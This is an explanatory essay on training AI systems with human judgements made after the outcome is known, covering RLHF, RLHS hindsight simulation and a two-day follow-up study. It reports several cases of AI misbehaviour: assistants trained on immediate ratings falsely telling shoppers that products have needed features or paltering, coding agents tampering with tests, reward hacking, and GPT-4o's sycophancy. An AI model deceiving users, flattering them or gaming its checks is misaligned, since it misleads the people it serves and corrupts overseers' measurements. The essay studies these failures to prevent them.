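# Learning human values from judgements made after the outcome is known

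## Why some rewards must come from people who judge the result

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they do and adjusting them to raise the score. A programmer can write a scoring rule for some tasks, but for many others nobody can, so people have to judge how good the result was. In the method described here, people score a system's output after seeing at least some of its consequences.

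A chess program needs no human judge because the rules of chess determine who won. A few lines of code, written before the program has played any games, can check the result. Software tests work in much the same way. A programmer specifies which output a function must return for a given input, and the computer runs the function and checks whether the output matches.

A system that advises people on which job offer to accept could also be rewarded by a rule, such as the salary after twelve months. It would then learn to recommend the best-paid job to everybody, including people who wanted shorter hours or a kinder boss. A longer rule that included hours and commuting time would do better, but somebody would still have to fix the weights in advance, and the right weights differ between people, who often don't know their own. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) makes the same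 point about programming tasks, where people often cannot spell out everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

Differences of taste alone don't require people to wait for an outcome before judging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this has no correct answer, so a reader's preference has to stand in for correctness. The reader can still judge right away because she has the whole of each poem. But someone who reads advice about a job has only a forecast to judge, because the job itself comes later.

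### The job adviser's timeline

Suppose a bookkeeper has two job offers, one from a large insurer and one from a family firm that pays a tenth less. In March she describes both to the adviser, which predicts how each job would probably turn out for her and recommends the family firm. She takes the job. Her commute is short from the first day, but the promised training course falls through in June. In November the owner hands the firm over to a daughter, whom the bookkeeper likes much more. The following March the developers ask her how good the advice was. She gives it 7 out of 10, and they use that rating to update the system.

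The assessor is the person whose judgement supplies the score. Here the assessor is also the user, though in other schemes a paid stranger judges. If the developers had asked her for an immediate rating at the end of the first conversation, it could have misled them, because she would have been rating a forecast of the outcome. Her 7 is a later assessment, and the twelve months between the advice and the 7 are the assessment delay. During those months the system keeps advising other people without her verdict.

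### How a judgement becomes training

This training is reinforcement learning. The reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase, so the bookkeeper's 7 is a reward or is used to compute one. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to do or say. It is now usually a large trained model that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The training algorithm samples answers from the policy, looks up their rewards and makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

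Training requires scoring more answers than any group of people could judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training one model for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, which comes to more than five million answers to score. Where the scores have to reflect human opinion, developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on a limited number of human judgements. It predicts the score a person would give to answers that no person has read.

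Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show people pairs of the model's answers to the same question and ask which is better, since most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They fit the reward model to these choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model.

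The fitting rests on a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians have had since the 1950s:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, and the sigmoid turns the difference r(A) − r(B) into the predicted probability that an assessor chooses A. Suppose answer A recommends the family firm and gives reasons, while answer B lists the merits of both jobs. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability is sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82. If the assessor chooses A, the penalty is small, −log 0.82, or about 0.2. If she chooses B, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.7, and the fitting procedure moves r(A) down and r(B) up. The procedure aims to keep the sum of these penalties low over all the recorded choices.

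The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent. A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore rank two answers to the bookkeeper, but its scores don't show whether either answer was good. The formula also assumes that all assessors share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues single out this assumption as unrealistic, and it seems especially odd for people choosing jobs.

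Comparisons suit answers that an assessor can read side by side, but the bookkeeper cannot take both jobs. After a year she can rate only how the job she took turned out, and the reward model has to learn from that single rating. Reward models have been trained without comparisons before. DeepSeek-AI trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own.

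### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the name "reward engineering problem" to the general question of how to score an agent's behaviour so that its best strategy is to make good decisions. The agent works through an episode and leaves a transcript of what it observed and did. An evaluator then reads the finished transcript and returns a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes the agent towards high rewards.

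Christiano assumes that the evaluator has unlimited access to someone who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. Judging the agent's output is still difficult, because the agent has information about how it produced the output that the evaluator may not have. For example, a forger needs only one original to copy a painting, but an expert would have to compare a painting with every other painting in existence to establish that it isn't a copy.

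Waiting a year narrows that gap for the job adviser, because the assessor now knows how the job went, which nobody could know in the first March. She still does not know why the system recommended the family firm, and a lucky guess can earn the same score of 7 as a sound prediction.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposes a way to train agents on tasks that, unlike games, have no built-in score. In tasks such as running a business or answering email, the aim exists only in the user's intentions. The proposal therefore separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from that feedback what the user wants. Reinforcement learning against the reward model trains the agent to achieve it. Both processes run at once, so the user can keep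 correcting the reward model as the agent improves.

Under this division, the user only has to evaluate outcomes. The bookkeeper, for example, can judge whether she is glad to have the job without knowing how a good careers adviser thinks. The learning algorithm has to work out which of the agent's earlier actions brought the outcome about, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

Leike and colleagues state that their proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and the second is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. The second assumption is plausible for the bookkeeper in the second March but doubtful in the first. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the things that make evaluation too hard for an unaided person, and give the example of releasing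 a new gene into an ecosystem. They propose training simpler AI systems to help the user evaluate. For a system that writes fantasy novels, these helpers might summarise the plot or check the grammar. That works when the evidence exists but is too long or too technical for the user to digest. In the first March, the evidence about the bookkeeper's year does not exist yet, so a helper could only offer another forecast.

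Whenever people make their judgements, the policy learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model has errors. Reward hacking occurs when training leads to answers that score high without being correspondingly good. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the answers people judged and still fail here, because training concentrates on the answers that the model overrates, many of them unlike anything in its data. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. A job adviser might similarly drift towards long, warm and confident answers, whether or not they helped the people who followed them. The penalty on drift slows this down. Fresh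 human judgements during training also allow developers to correct the reward model as its errors come to light, but such judgements are scarce in a scheme with a twelve-month delay.

### Where a program can do the checking

Developers avoid learned reward models where they can. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the suitable fields as mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. DeepSeek-AI rewarded a model only for correct final answers in the required format, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs. It had no program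 that could check answers in general conversation, so it used reward models there, with another language model judging helpfulness in place of human assessors. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, again because it feared reward hacking.

A programmed check can also fail to test what a task is meant to achieve. While training programming agents, the Qwen Team found tests that required a typing error in the output. It also found agents that passed by looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. The team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the agents' behaviour. Across three versions of a standard programming benchmark, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. So engineers can fix a flawed check, with some effort, when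 there is a right answer to check against.

Much of what people want from AI has no ground truth to check against. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of medical advice, DeepSeek-AI gives writing, and Liu and colleagues add helpfulness, safety and tone. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), programs can't check the vast majority of real-world tasks. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explain that progress on such tasks is harder because ground truth is missing, human annotation is expensive, and learned reward models are prone to hacking. The working rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is to make a task verifiable if at all possible. That is sensible engineering, though it also draws effort towards the tasks that suit the method.

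One workaround is the rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks for each answer. Motwani and colleagues report that a method that changes the criteria during training improved on their starting model by 14.6% on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Fixed criteria are easier to game. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" regardless of content. A rubric can check that the job adviser's answer asked about the commute and mentioned the pension, but it scores only the text of the advice, which doesn't show how the bookkeeper's year went.

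### What any scheme has to settle

Developers who use human assessors for such tasks must decide when to ask for the judgement. A bookkeeper who took a job after an AI system advised her knows her commute and colleagues after a month. After a year she also knows about the firm's training course and its new owner. After five years she might know how the job affected her career, but by then the developers will probably have retired the system.

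Developers also have to decide what the assessor sees. She may reread the original advice or rely on memory. She may judge by the outcome alone, or she may also learn what information the system had when it gave the advice, which would help her separate good advice from good luck. Developers can even show her an outcome simulated by a model instead of the real one, which removes the wait but introduces the model's errors.

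Cost largely determines how many cases people judge. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers, and describes expert review as faithful and hard to game but unable to scale. Suppose the adviser serves 100,000 people a month, the developers write to one in a hundred of them a year later, and a third reply. The developers would then receive about 330 assessments a month, starting in month thirteen, while this kind of training can use millions of scores.

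Unless the developers are willing to leave the system unchanged for a year, they need something to train it on in the meantime. They can use a provisional reward, an estimate of the later assessment, until the real one arrives. Or they can avoid the wait by using advance approval, which rewards advice according to how good its expected consequences look to the assessor now.

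## Rating advice after its consequences are shown

Developers who cannot wait a year for the bookkeeper's verdict could have a language model write an account of how the job probably turned out. She would read it and then rate the advice, within an hour of the first conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with shopping advice in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They compared the method with ordinary RLHF based on immediate ratings.

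The abstract of a workshop version of *RLHS* attributes the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". Simulating the consequences of advice replaces the delay. It also avoids exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice, which Liang and colleagues consider both an ethical and a practical problem.

### Why a hopeful forecast earns a high rating

A person who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to predict how it will turn out, and her prediction depends partly on what the assistant has just told her. To describe this problem, Liang and colleagues write z for her state of mind after the conversation and s for the facts about the world, such as which features a television really has. EU(s, z) is the benefit she can expect over time if the facts are s and she acts on z.

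Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the facts as she believes them to be after the conversation

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the facts as a separate world model predicts them

A world model predicts what will happen. Both quantities depend on z, because what she has heard affects what she buys. But the foresight value also depends on how likely she believes each outcome of the purchase is, so the assistant's words can raise it without changing the goods.

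Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The right set is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. The description of the cheapest set leaves out its resolution, and a fair estimate is that it has a 30 per cent chance of being 8K. If the assistant tells her the estimate, she can expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying the set, so she leaves with nothing, for a value of 0. If the assistant instead says the set is 8K, she may be 95 per cent sure of it. She then expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and buys the set.

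An immediate rating that tracks her expectations will give the false claim 0.90 and the honest answer 0. A rating that tracks hindsight value will give the false claim −0.4, because the world model still assigns 8K a 30 per cent chance. The deception can arise without anyone intending it, since training favours whatever gets high ratings. Liang and colleagues use "positive illusion" for the resulting behaviour, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and leaves out bad ones.

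Asking assessors to think about the future doesn't solve this. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four anonymous replies to a person seeking advice, and one prompt asked them to imagine that the person followed the advice for the next few months. The raters still had to predict the consequences themselves, just after reading the advice.

The hindsight value helps only if the world model is separate. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping it separate by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. If the prompt included the assistant's sales talk, a language model might carry the false claim into the simulated outcome, and the assistant would again earn rewards for making it.

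### How far ahead the assessor has to see

An account of the future has to stop somewhere, whether it is real or simulated. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that stopping causes. They assume that the benefit to the person at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. They then compare two policies by their consequences up to step N. The difference they estimate can miss the true difference by at most:

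γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

This limit is the most that the benefits after step N could add up to. If γ is 0.9 and the benefit at each step ranges from 0 to 1, the benefits over the whole future add up to at most 10. An assessor who sees only the first step (N = 0) could be wrong by as much as 9. At N = 20 the limit is about 1.09, and at N = 50 it is about 0.05.

A second result applies this to comparisons, using the sigmoid formula developers use to fit reward models. Suppose the true difference between two outcomes is 1.5, so that an assessor who saw everything would choose the better one with probability 0.82. For an assessor who has seen 50 steps, that probability must lie between 0.81 and 0.82. After 20 steps it could be from 0.60 to 0.93, and at N = 0 it could take almost any value.

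These figures depend heavily on γ. With γ = 0.99, the whole future is worth 100, and the limit is still about 60 after 50 steps. If each step is a month of the bookkeeper's life and γ = 0.9, twelve months leave about 2.5 out of 10 unseen, a quarter of everything that matters to her about the job.

The limit covers only the effect of stopping early. It assumes that the assessor sees everything up to step N and weighs it correctly, apart from random slips in her choices. It does not cover the mistakes of a bookkeeper who has forgotten about the cancelled training course, or who credits the adviser with a lucky change of owner. It also does not cover errors in the simulation, so a 50-step account can satisfy the limit and still be false from the third step on.

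The limit also does not measure the fault that Liang and colleagues find in immediate ratings. They treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, which would suit an assessor who counted only the first step. Real assessors also forecast the later steps, and the formula has no term for how far an assistant can push that forecast from the truth.

### How RLHS trains an assistant

Each training case begins with a randomly generated shop that offers three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product has a price and eight other features, each of which is present, absent or unspecified. The assistant's prompt contains the full list. The customer sees at most the prices, and has one requirement she will not give up, such as 8K resolution. In many cases she also wants the cheapest product that meets it.

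Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, plays the customer. It asks the assistant about the products, writes out its reasoning, and then chooses one of the three products or none. The world model, which is also Llama-3.1-70B in the main experiments, then produces the outcome, which is whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed. The customer receives limited information about the outcome under "partial hindsight", as a real buyer would, and all of it under "oracle hindsight", including facts about the products not bought.

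The customer goes through this in two shops and then chooses the one with the more satisfactory service. For ordinary RLHF, Liang and colleagues asked for the same choice straight after the conversations, before any outcome. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and kept 1,000 of them for validation.

They trained assistants on these comparisons in two main ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for the usual RLHF steps, in which a reward model scores the assistant's new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new answers. For each comparison it uses the penalty

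−log sigmoid(β [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))])

where A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, p is the probability that the assistant gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a constant. Before training the two ratios are 1 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The penalty then falls to about 0.63.

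A simulator can also produce a year in each of the bookkeeper's two jobs, one at the insurer and one at the family firm, and she can say which year she would rather have had.

### Results in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues measured the customer's satisfaction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and what they called true utility on 1,200 new scenarios. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the required feature. If her purchase has the feature, true utility is the lowest price at which she could have got that feature, divided by the price she paid. For example, if she needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

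The main results are for Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, trained with PPO:

| Basis of the training comparisons | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction but an average purchase score of −0.71. Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought a product that lacked the feature they needed. An assistant that persuaded every customer not to buy would have scored 0. The hindsight-trained assistant scored only slightly higher than that, but this was still a large improvement over −0.71.

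In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did, while the one trained with partial hindsight told her that none did. Answers like the second would help explain why satisfaction dropped to 0.41, since some customers now heard that the shop didn't have what they wanted.

With DPO, immediate ratings led to a utility of −0.51, which is bad but significantly better than PPO's −0.71. One likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and can find ones the reward model overrates, while DPO learns only from answers already in the data. Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18 with both algorithms. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, and in two other settings, where assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

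The training also affected answers that had nothing to do with shopping. On the question-answering part of TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 for avoiding invented facts. It scored 0.38 after RLHF on the shopping data and 0.52 after RLHS. On HaluEval, a similar test, the scores in the same order were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58, so RLHS avoided the drop caused by RLHF but hardly improved on the original model.

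In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how training on immediate ratings had changed the models. They reused the RLHF models from the shopping experiments and controlled the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When the product's description did not mention the required feature, the original Llama-3-8B claimed 20.9% of the time that the product had it, compared with 84.5% after RLHF. When the description stated that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

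After RLHF, the model's statements to customers followed the probabilities it assigned to the facts much less closely, though it had not become confused about the products. The researchers measured those probabilities with separate multiple-choice questions. They also counted cases of paltering, which means saying true things in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risks. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. A program that checked each sentence against the product list would not catch paltering, but a customer who ended up with the wrong television would have reason to rate the answer lower.

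### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through the study recruitment site Prolific. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of two assistants. Both assistants were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, so the study did not test the PPO model that had reached −0.71. Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about the price, or decide. The models had generated their replies beforehand.

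Each participant gave the assistant an immediate rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everybody rated the assistant again. Finally, the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated a regret rate from the returns.

| | RLHF assistant | RLHS assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
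| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS assistant, and might even have chosen the RLHF one. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the RLHS assistant but not for the RLHF assistant. This makes sense if the RLHS assistant left people with accurate expectations, because their first impressions would then have contained some information about the result.

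The study shows that people, and not only language models, give high ratings to an assistant that misleads them and lower ratings when they find out. It shows much less about how people rate advice after living with a decision, because the outcome was a message on a screen moments after an imaginary television purchase, and half the participants finished within five minutes. Forgetting and intervening events also affect real follow-up ratings, which people give days or weeks later.

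The regret rate has a similar limit, because people who regret a real decision may have many reasons. A shopper in the study who returned a television had one obvious reason, that it lacked the feature she had asked for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, therefore counts regret only if the user links it to something she did under the AI's influence. Remarks such as "I'm so stupid" don't qualify, and neither does regret that the user blames on a human adviser or on her circumstances. By that standard, if a bookkeeper regretted choosing the family firm because its owner retired, her regret would not count against the job adviser.

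### A test where the answer is known

Llama-3.1-70B, not people, made every comparison used in training. Liang and colleagues checked its judgements against people's in only ten scenarios, each judged by thirty participants. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine.

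Liang and colleagues also wrote the utility formula themselves. The formula uses only the list of features, the prices and the customer's choice, so a program could have calculated the utility and used it directly as the reward, much as DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers in mathematics. They needed such a formula to find out whether the ratings were misleading, but this meant testing the method on a task that doesn't require it.

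The bookkeeper has no such formula, and even after a simulated year she would have to weigh the short commute against the cancelled course. The customer in the shop has hardly anything to weigh, having a single requirement and, at most, a wish to pay less. Liang and colleagues recognise that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people, and suggest adapting the simulations to each user as future work.

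Hindsight cannot correct an assistant for outcomes that the assessor never sees, as one reported failure shows. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the description of a third, at $584, didn't include this information. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine and called it the only one that met her requirement. She bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain about the outcome she saw, although she had paid $180 more than she needed to.

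### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model does little harm because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting what the assessor believes. They cite the experiment in which the assistant's own model generated the outcomes. It was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B, but utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 when Llama-3.1-70B generated the outcomes and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

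The argument deals with deception, but an honest adviser can still learn to give bad advice. Suppose people like the bookkeeper would on average rate a year at a large insurer 6.5 out of 10 and a year at a family firm 6.0. If the simulator makes family firms look better than they are, and assessors rate its simulated years there 7, training will teach the adviser to recommend family firms. The adviser will not have exaggerated, and each assessor will sincerely approve of the year she reads about. Running the simulator more often will not correct the error, because each run will repeat it.

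Training also tends to find such errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the gap between a simulator and the real world as the same problem as reward hacking. It proposes choosing the simulator, or the reward model, so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

the largest value, over all policies an agent might learn, of |true value of the policy − predicted value of the policy|

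By this measure, average accuracy is not enough for a simulator, just as it is not enough for a reward model. For a job adviser, the simulator would have to be accurate about the advice that the trained adviser gives, including advice that no human careers adviser would have given. Where nobody can compute the true value, the paper uses human feedback to sample the error. Developers who use simulated outcomes therefore need fewer real later assessments, but they still need some to find out where the simulator is wrong.

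The risk is greater when the adviser and the simulator share errors, as two copies of one model will. If both have learned the same mistaken idea about insurers or family firms, a recommendation based on it will lead to a simulated year that confirms it, and the assessor has no other evidence. The shopping experiment hardly tests this, because its outcome was only whether a product had a certain feature, which the scenario had already specified. Predicting a year at work requires knowledge of the world, and two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes about that.

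Long simulations are also difficult because language models don't reliably keep track of what has happened and who knows about it. *E2SIM* (2026) presents a system that simulates people's working and private lives over long periods and tracks this information explicitly. At each point in time, the system proposes goals for a character, generates possible actions and outcomes, and applies the outcome that occurs to both the character and the shared world. A character learns of an event only when it becomes visible to her, so a simulated bookkeeper would not hear of the cancelled course until June. Without explicit tracking, the model's output did not consistently reflect earlier events, even when it was given the full history and instructed to avoid earlier mistakes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for processes with many stages.

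### Simulating the assessor

In the main RLHS experiments, a language model predicted the outcome, played the shopper and judged the service. Errors in either the simulated person or the predicted outcome can mislead training. Several papers from 2026 measure how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, observe that current simulators tend to behave like one generic user. They give a simulator a written description of a real person, have it hold a conversation in that person's place, and compare the result with the original conversation. In one test, a language model scored the likeness at 3.41 out of 10 with the first descriptions, 4.93 after one round of corrections to them, and 6.10 after ten rounds. The researchers call these corrections "hindsight feedback", but the feedback is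 on the description of the user, and nobody in the experiment judges advice by its consequences.

Other measurements come closer to what an assessor does. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that, on document-writing tasks, the ratings of a small model trained for the purpose had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, compared with 0.23 for one without that training. *TellOnce* (2026) tested simulated users of programming assistants on 357 occasions when one of five AI researchers had corrected a real assistant. The simulated correction identified the preference behind the researcher's correction 67% of the time. Both results are far below the perfect agreement that Liang and colleagues found in their ten shopping scenarios, probably because it is much easier to predict whether someone wants an 8K television than to predict their taste in prose or code.

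Imitating how a person writes is also different from predicting how they will judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a simulator by rewarding replies that a judge mistakes for the real user's. Such a simulator might write exactly what the bookkeeper would type in March, but it hasn't been trained to predict the rating of 7 she gives a year later.

### Follow-up work

Liang, Hu and colleagues published *RLHS* in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. No independent group appears to have repeated its experiments. *Machine Bullshit* adds detail about the harm from immediate ratings, but it cannot independently confirm that harm because it comes from the same group and uses the same RLHF models. It also doesn't test hindsight as a remedy.

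The closest successor, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), has the same lead author. It describes a system that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences, and states that the hindsight idea "directly motivates" part of that system. The system asks about anything unclear before acting, then lets the user see the result and object. In one example, a user called Kate has said that she likes Coke. When the system brings her one, she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the system adds this to its memory.

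The paper gives a mathematical reason for the second step. If a user's preferences change K times over T tasks and the system gets no feedback on its results, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, because the system cannot detect the changes and so does not ask about them. If it corrects its memory after the first mistake that follows each change, it makes at most about K mistakes. For 1,000 drinks and five changes of taste, that is about five wrong drinks. The proof assumes that the user's objection reveals the right choice immediately. This is realistic for drinks, but a job adviser would repeat the same mistake for a year before the first objection arrived.

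Even an immediate reaction can be hard to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), simulated shoppers react after an AI assistant has bought something for them, and a model turns the reaction into a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or marks it as unclear. One type of shopper complains politely by thanking the assistant and then rephrasing the same request. Counting thanks as approval would score this as a success. The system therefore checks first whether the reaction is a clear verdict, and uses a separate question to score it.

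### Engagement and endorsement

Companies have far more data on what people click, like and share than on what they later think of it, and several simulators from 2026 predict these immediate reactions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained one on records from a short-video platform. They started with 636 million events from 2.5 million users and selected 435,000 samples, each with a long history of one user's activity. Given such a history and a new video, the simulator predicts whether the user will like, share, favourite or dislike the video and what comment they might leave.

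The researchers then used the simulator to train a recommender. The recommender proposes several items for the same user, and the simulator predicts her reactions to each. The reward for each item is a weighted sum of those predicted reactions. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. If four items have predicted ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3, the recommender becomes more likely to propose the first and less likely to propose the last. Real users can't provide this comparison, because watching one video changes the state they are in when they watch the next.

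Like RLHS, the engagement simulator uses a model to predict what will follow from a system's output, and turns the prediction into a reward before any real person is affected. In RLHS, an assessor sees the simulated consequence and decides whether the advice was good, whereas the engagement simulator uses the predicted reaction itself as the reward. Li and colleagues note that developers can change the weights to suit "different business objectives".

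A like shows engagement, which is what a person does in the moment, while endorsement is her judgement that it was worth doing, made once she knows the outcome. Someone might watch videos until two in the morning, press like on most of them, and wish the next day that she had gone to bed. A simulator that predicted her likes perfectly would train the recommender to keep her up, so predicting them more accurately would not help her. The star ratings that Li and colleagues used as the reward in their recommendation experiments lie somewhere between engagement and endorsement, since people often review a book after they have read it.

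*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) predicts how people respond to online advertisements. Training raised the score on a standard measure of accuracy from 55 to 62 out of 100. Better predictions help an advertiser identify who will respond, but they don't measure whether buyers were glad of what they bought.

Inferring satisfaction from behaviour is difficult too. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above search results and clicks on nothing may have found her answer or given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studies these summaries. Two fixed rules, based on earlier experience of what users' behaviour implies, predicted reported satisfaction less well than a method that reasoned about the behaviour in each case. The paper concludes that the old assumptions don't carry over directly to these summaries.

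## Collecting people's real judgements days or weeks later

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

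Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because these users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on the same kind of immediate reaction as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose the reward's faults. The case is less conclusive than the simulated shop in RLHS because OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, but it happened in a product that 500 million people used each week.

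In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. The direct way is to ask people again once they know more. Counting how often they come back would measure engagement, which flattery might well increase.

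### Asking again when an email arrives

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a Chrome extension that does this for everyday conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A separate language model sorts each conversation, as it happens, into one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or careers. If the topic fits, BITE opens a small window for the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness.

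BITE then checks the emails that the user opens in Gmail. When one has the same topic as an earlier conversation, it compares the words in the two texts:

similarity = number of different words found in both texts / number of different words found in either text

If the similarity is above 0.5, a second window shows the original question and answer with a summary of related activity. It includes questions about whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether she would now rate it differently. A traveller who asked ChatGPT about cheap destinations might see this window when her booking confirmation arrives.

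The threshold is hard to reach when the two texts differ greatly in length. If a conversation contains 400 different words and an email contains 60, the similarity cannot exceed 60/400, or 0.15, even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation. So a short note confirming the bookkeeper's start date would never trigger a question about her long discussion of two jobs. The rule can also match an unrelated email that uses the same vocabulary. Gebreegziabher and colleagues use a match only as a reason to ask the user, because it doesn't prove that the user followed the advice or that the advice caused anything.

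### What changed in two days

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Homework accounted for 69% of the captured use, shopping for 9.6% and travel for 5.8%, while career advice was rarer. The study reports how the ratings changed for five of the six questions:

| Rating | Times raised | Times lowered | Average change | p-value |
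|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

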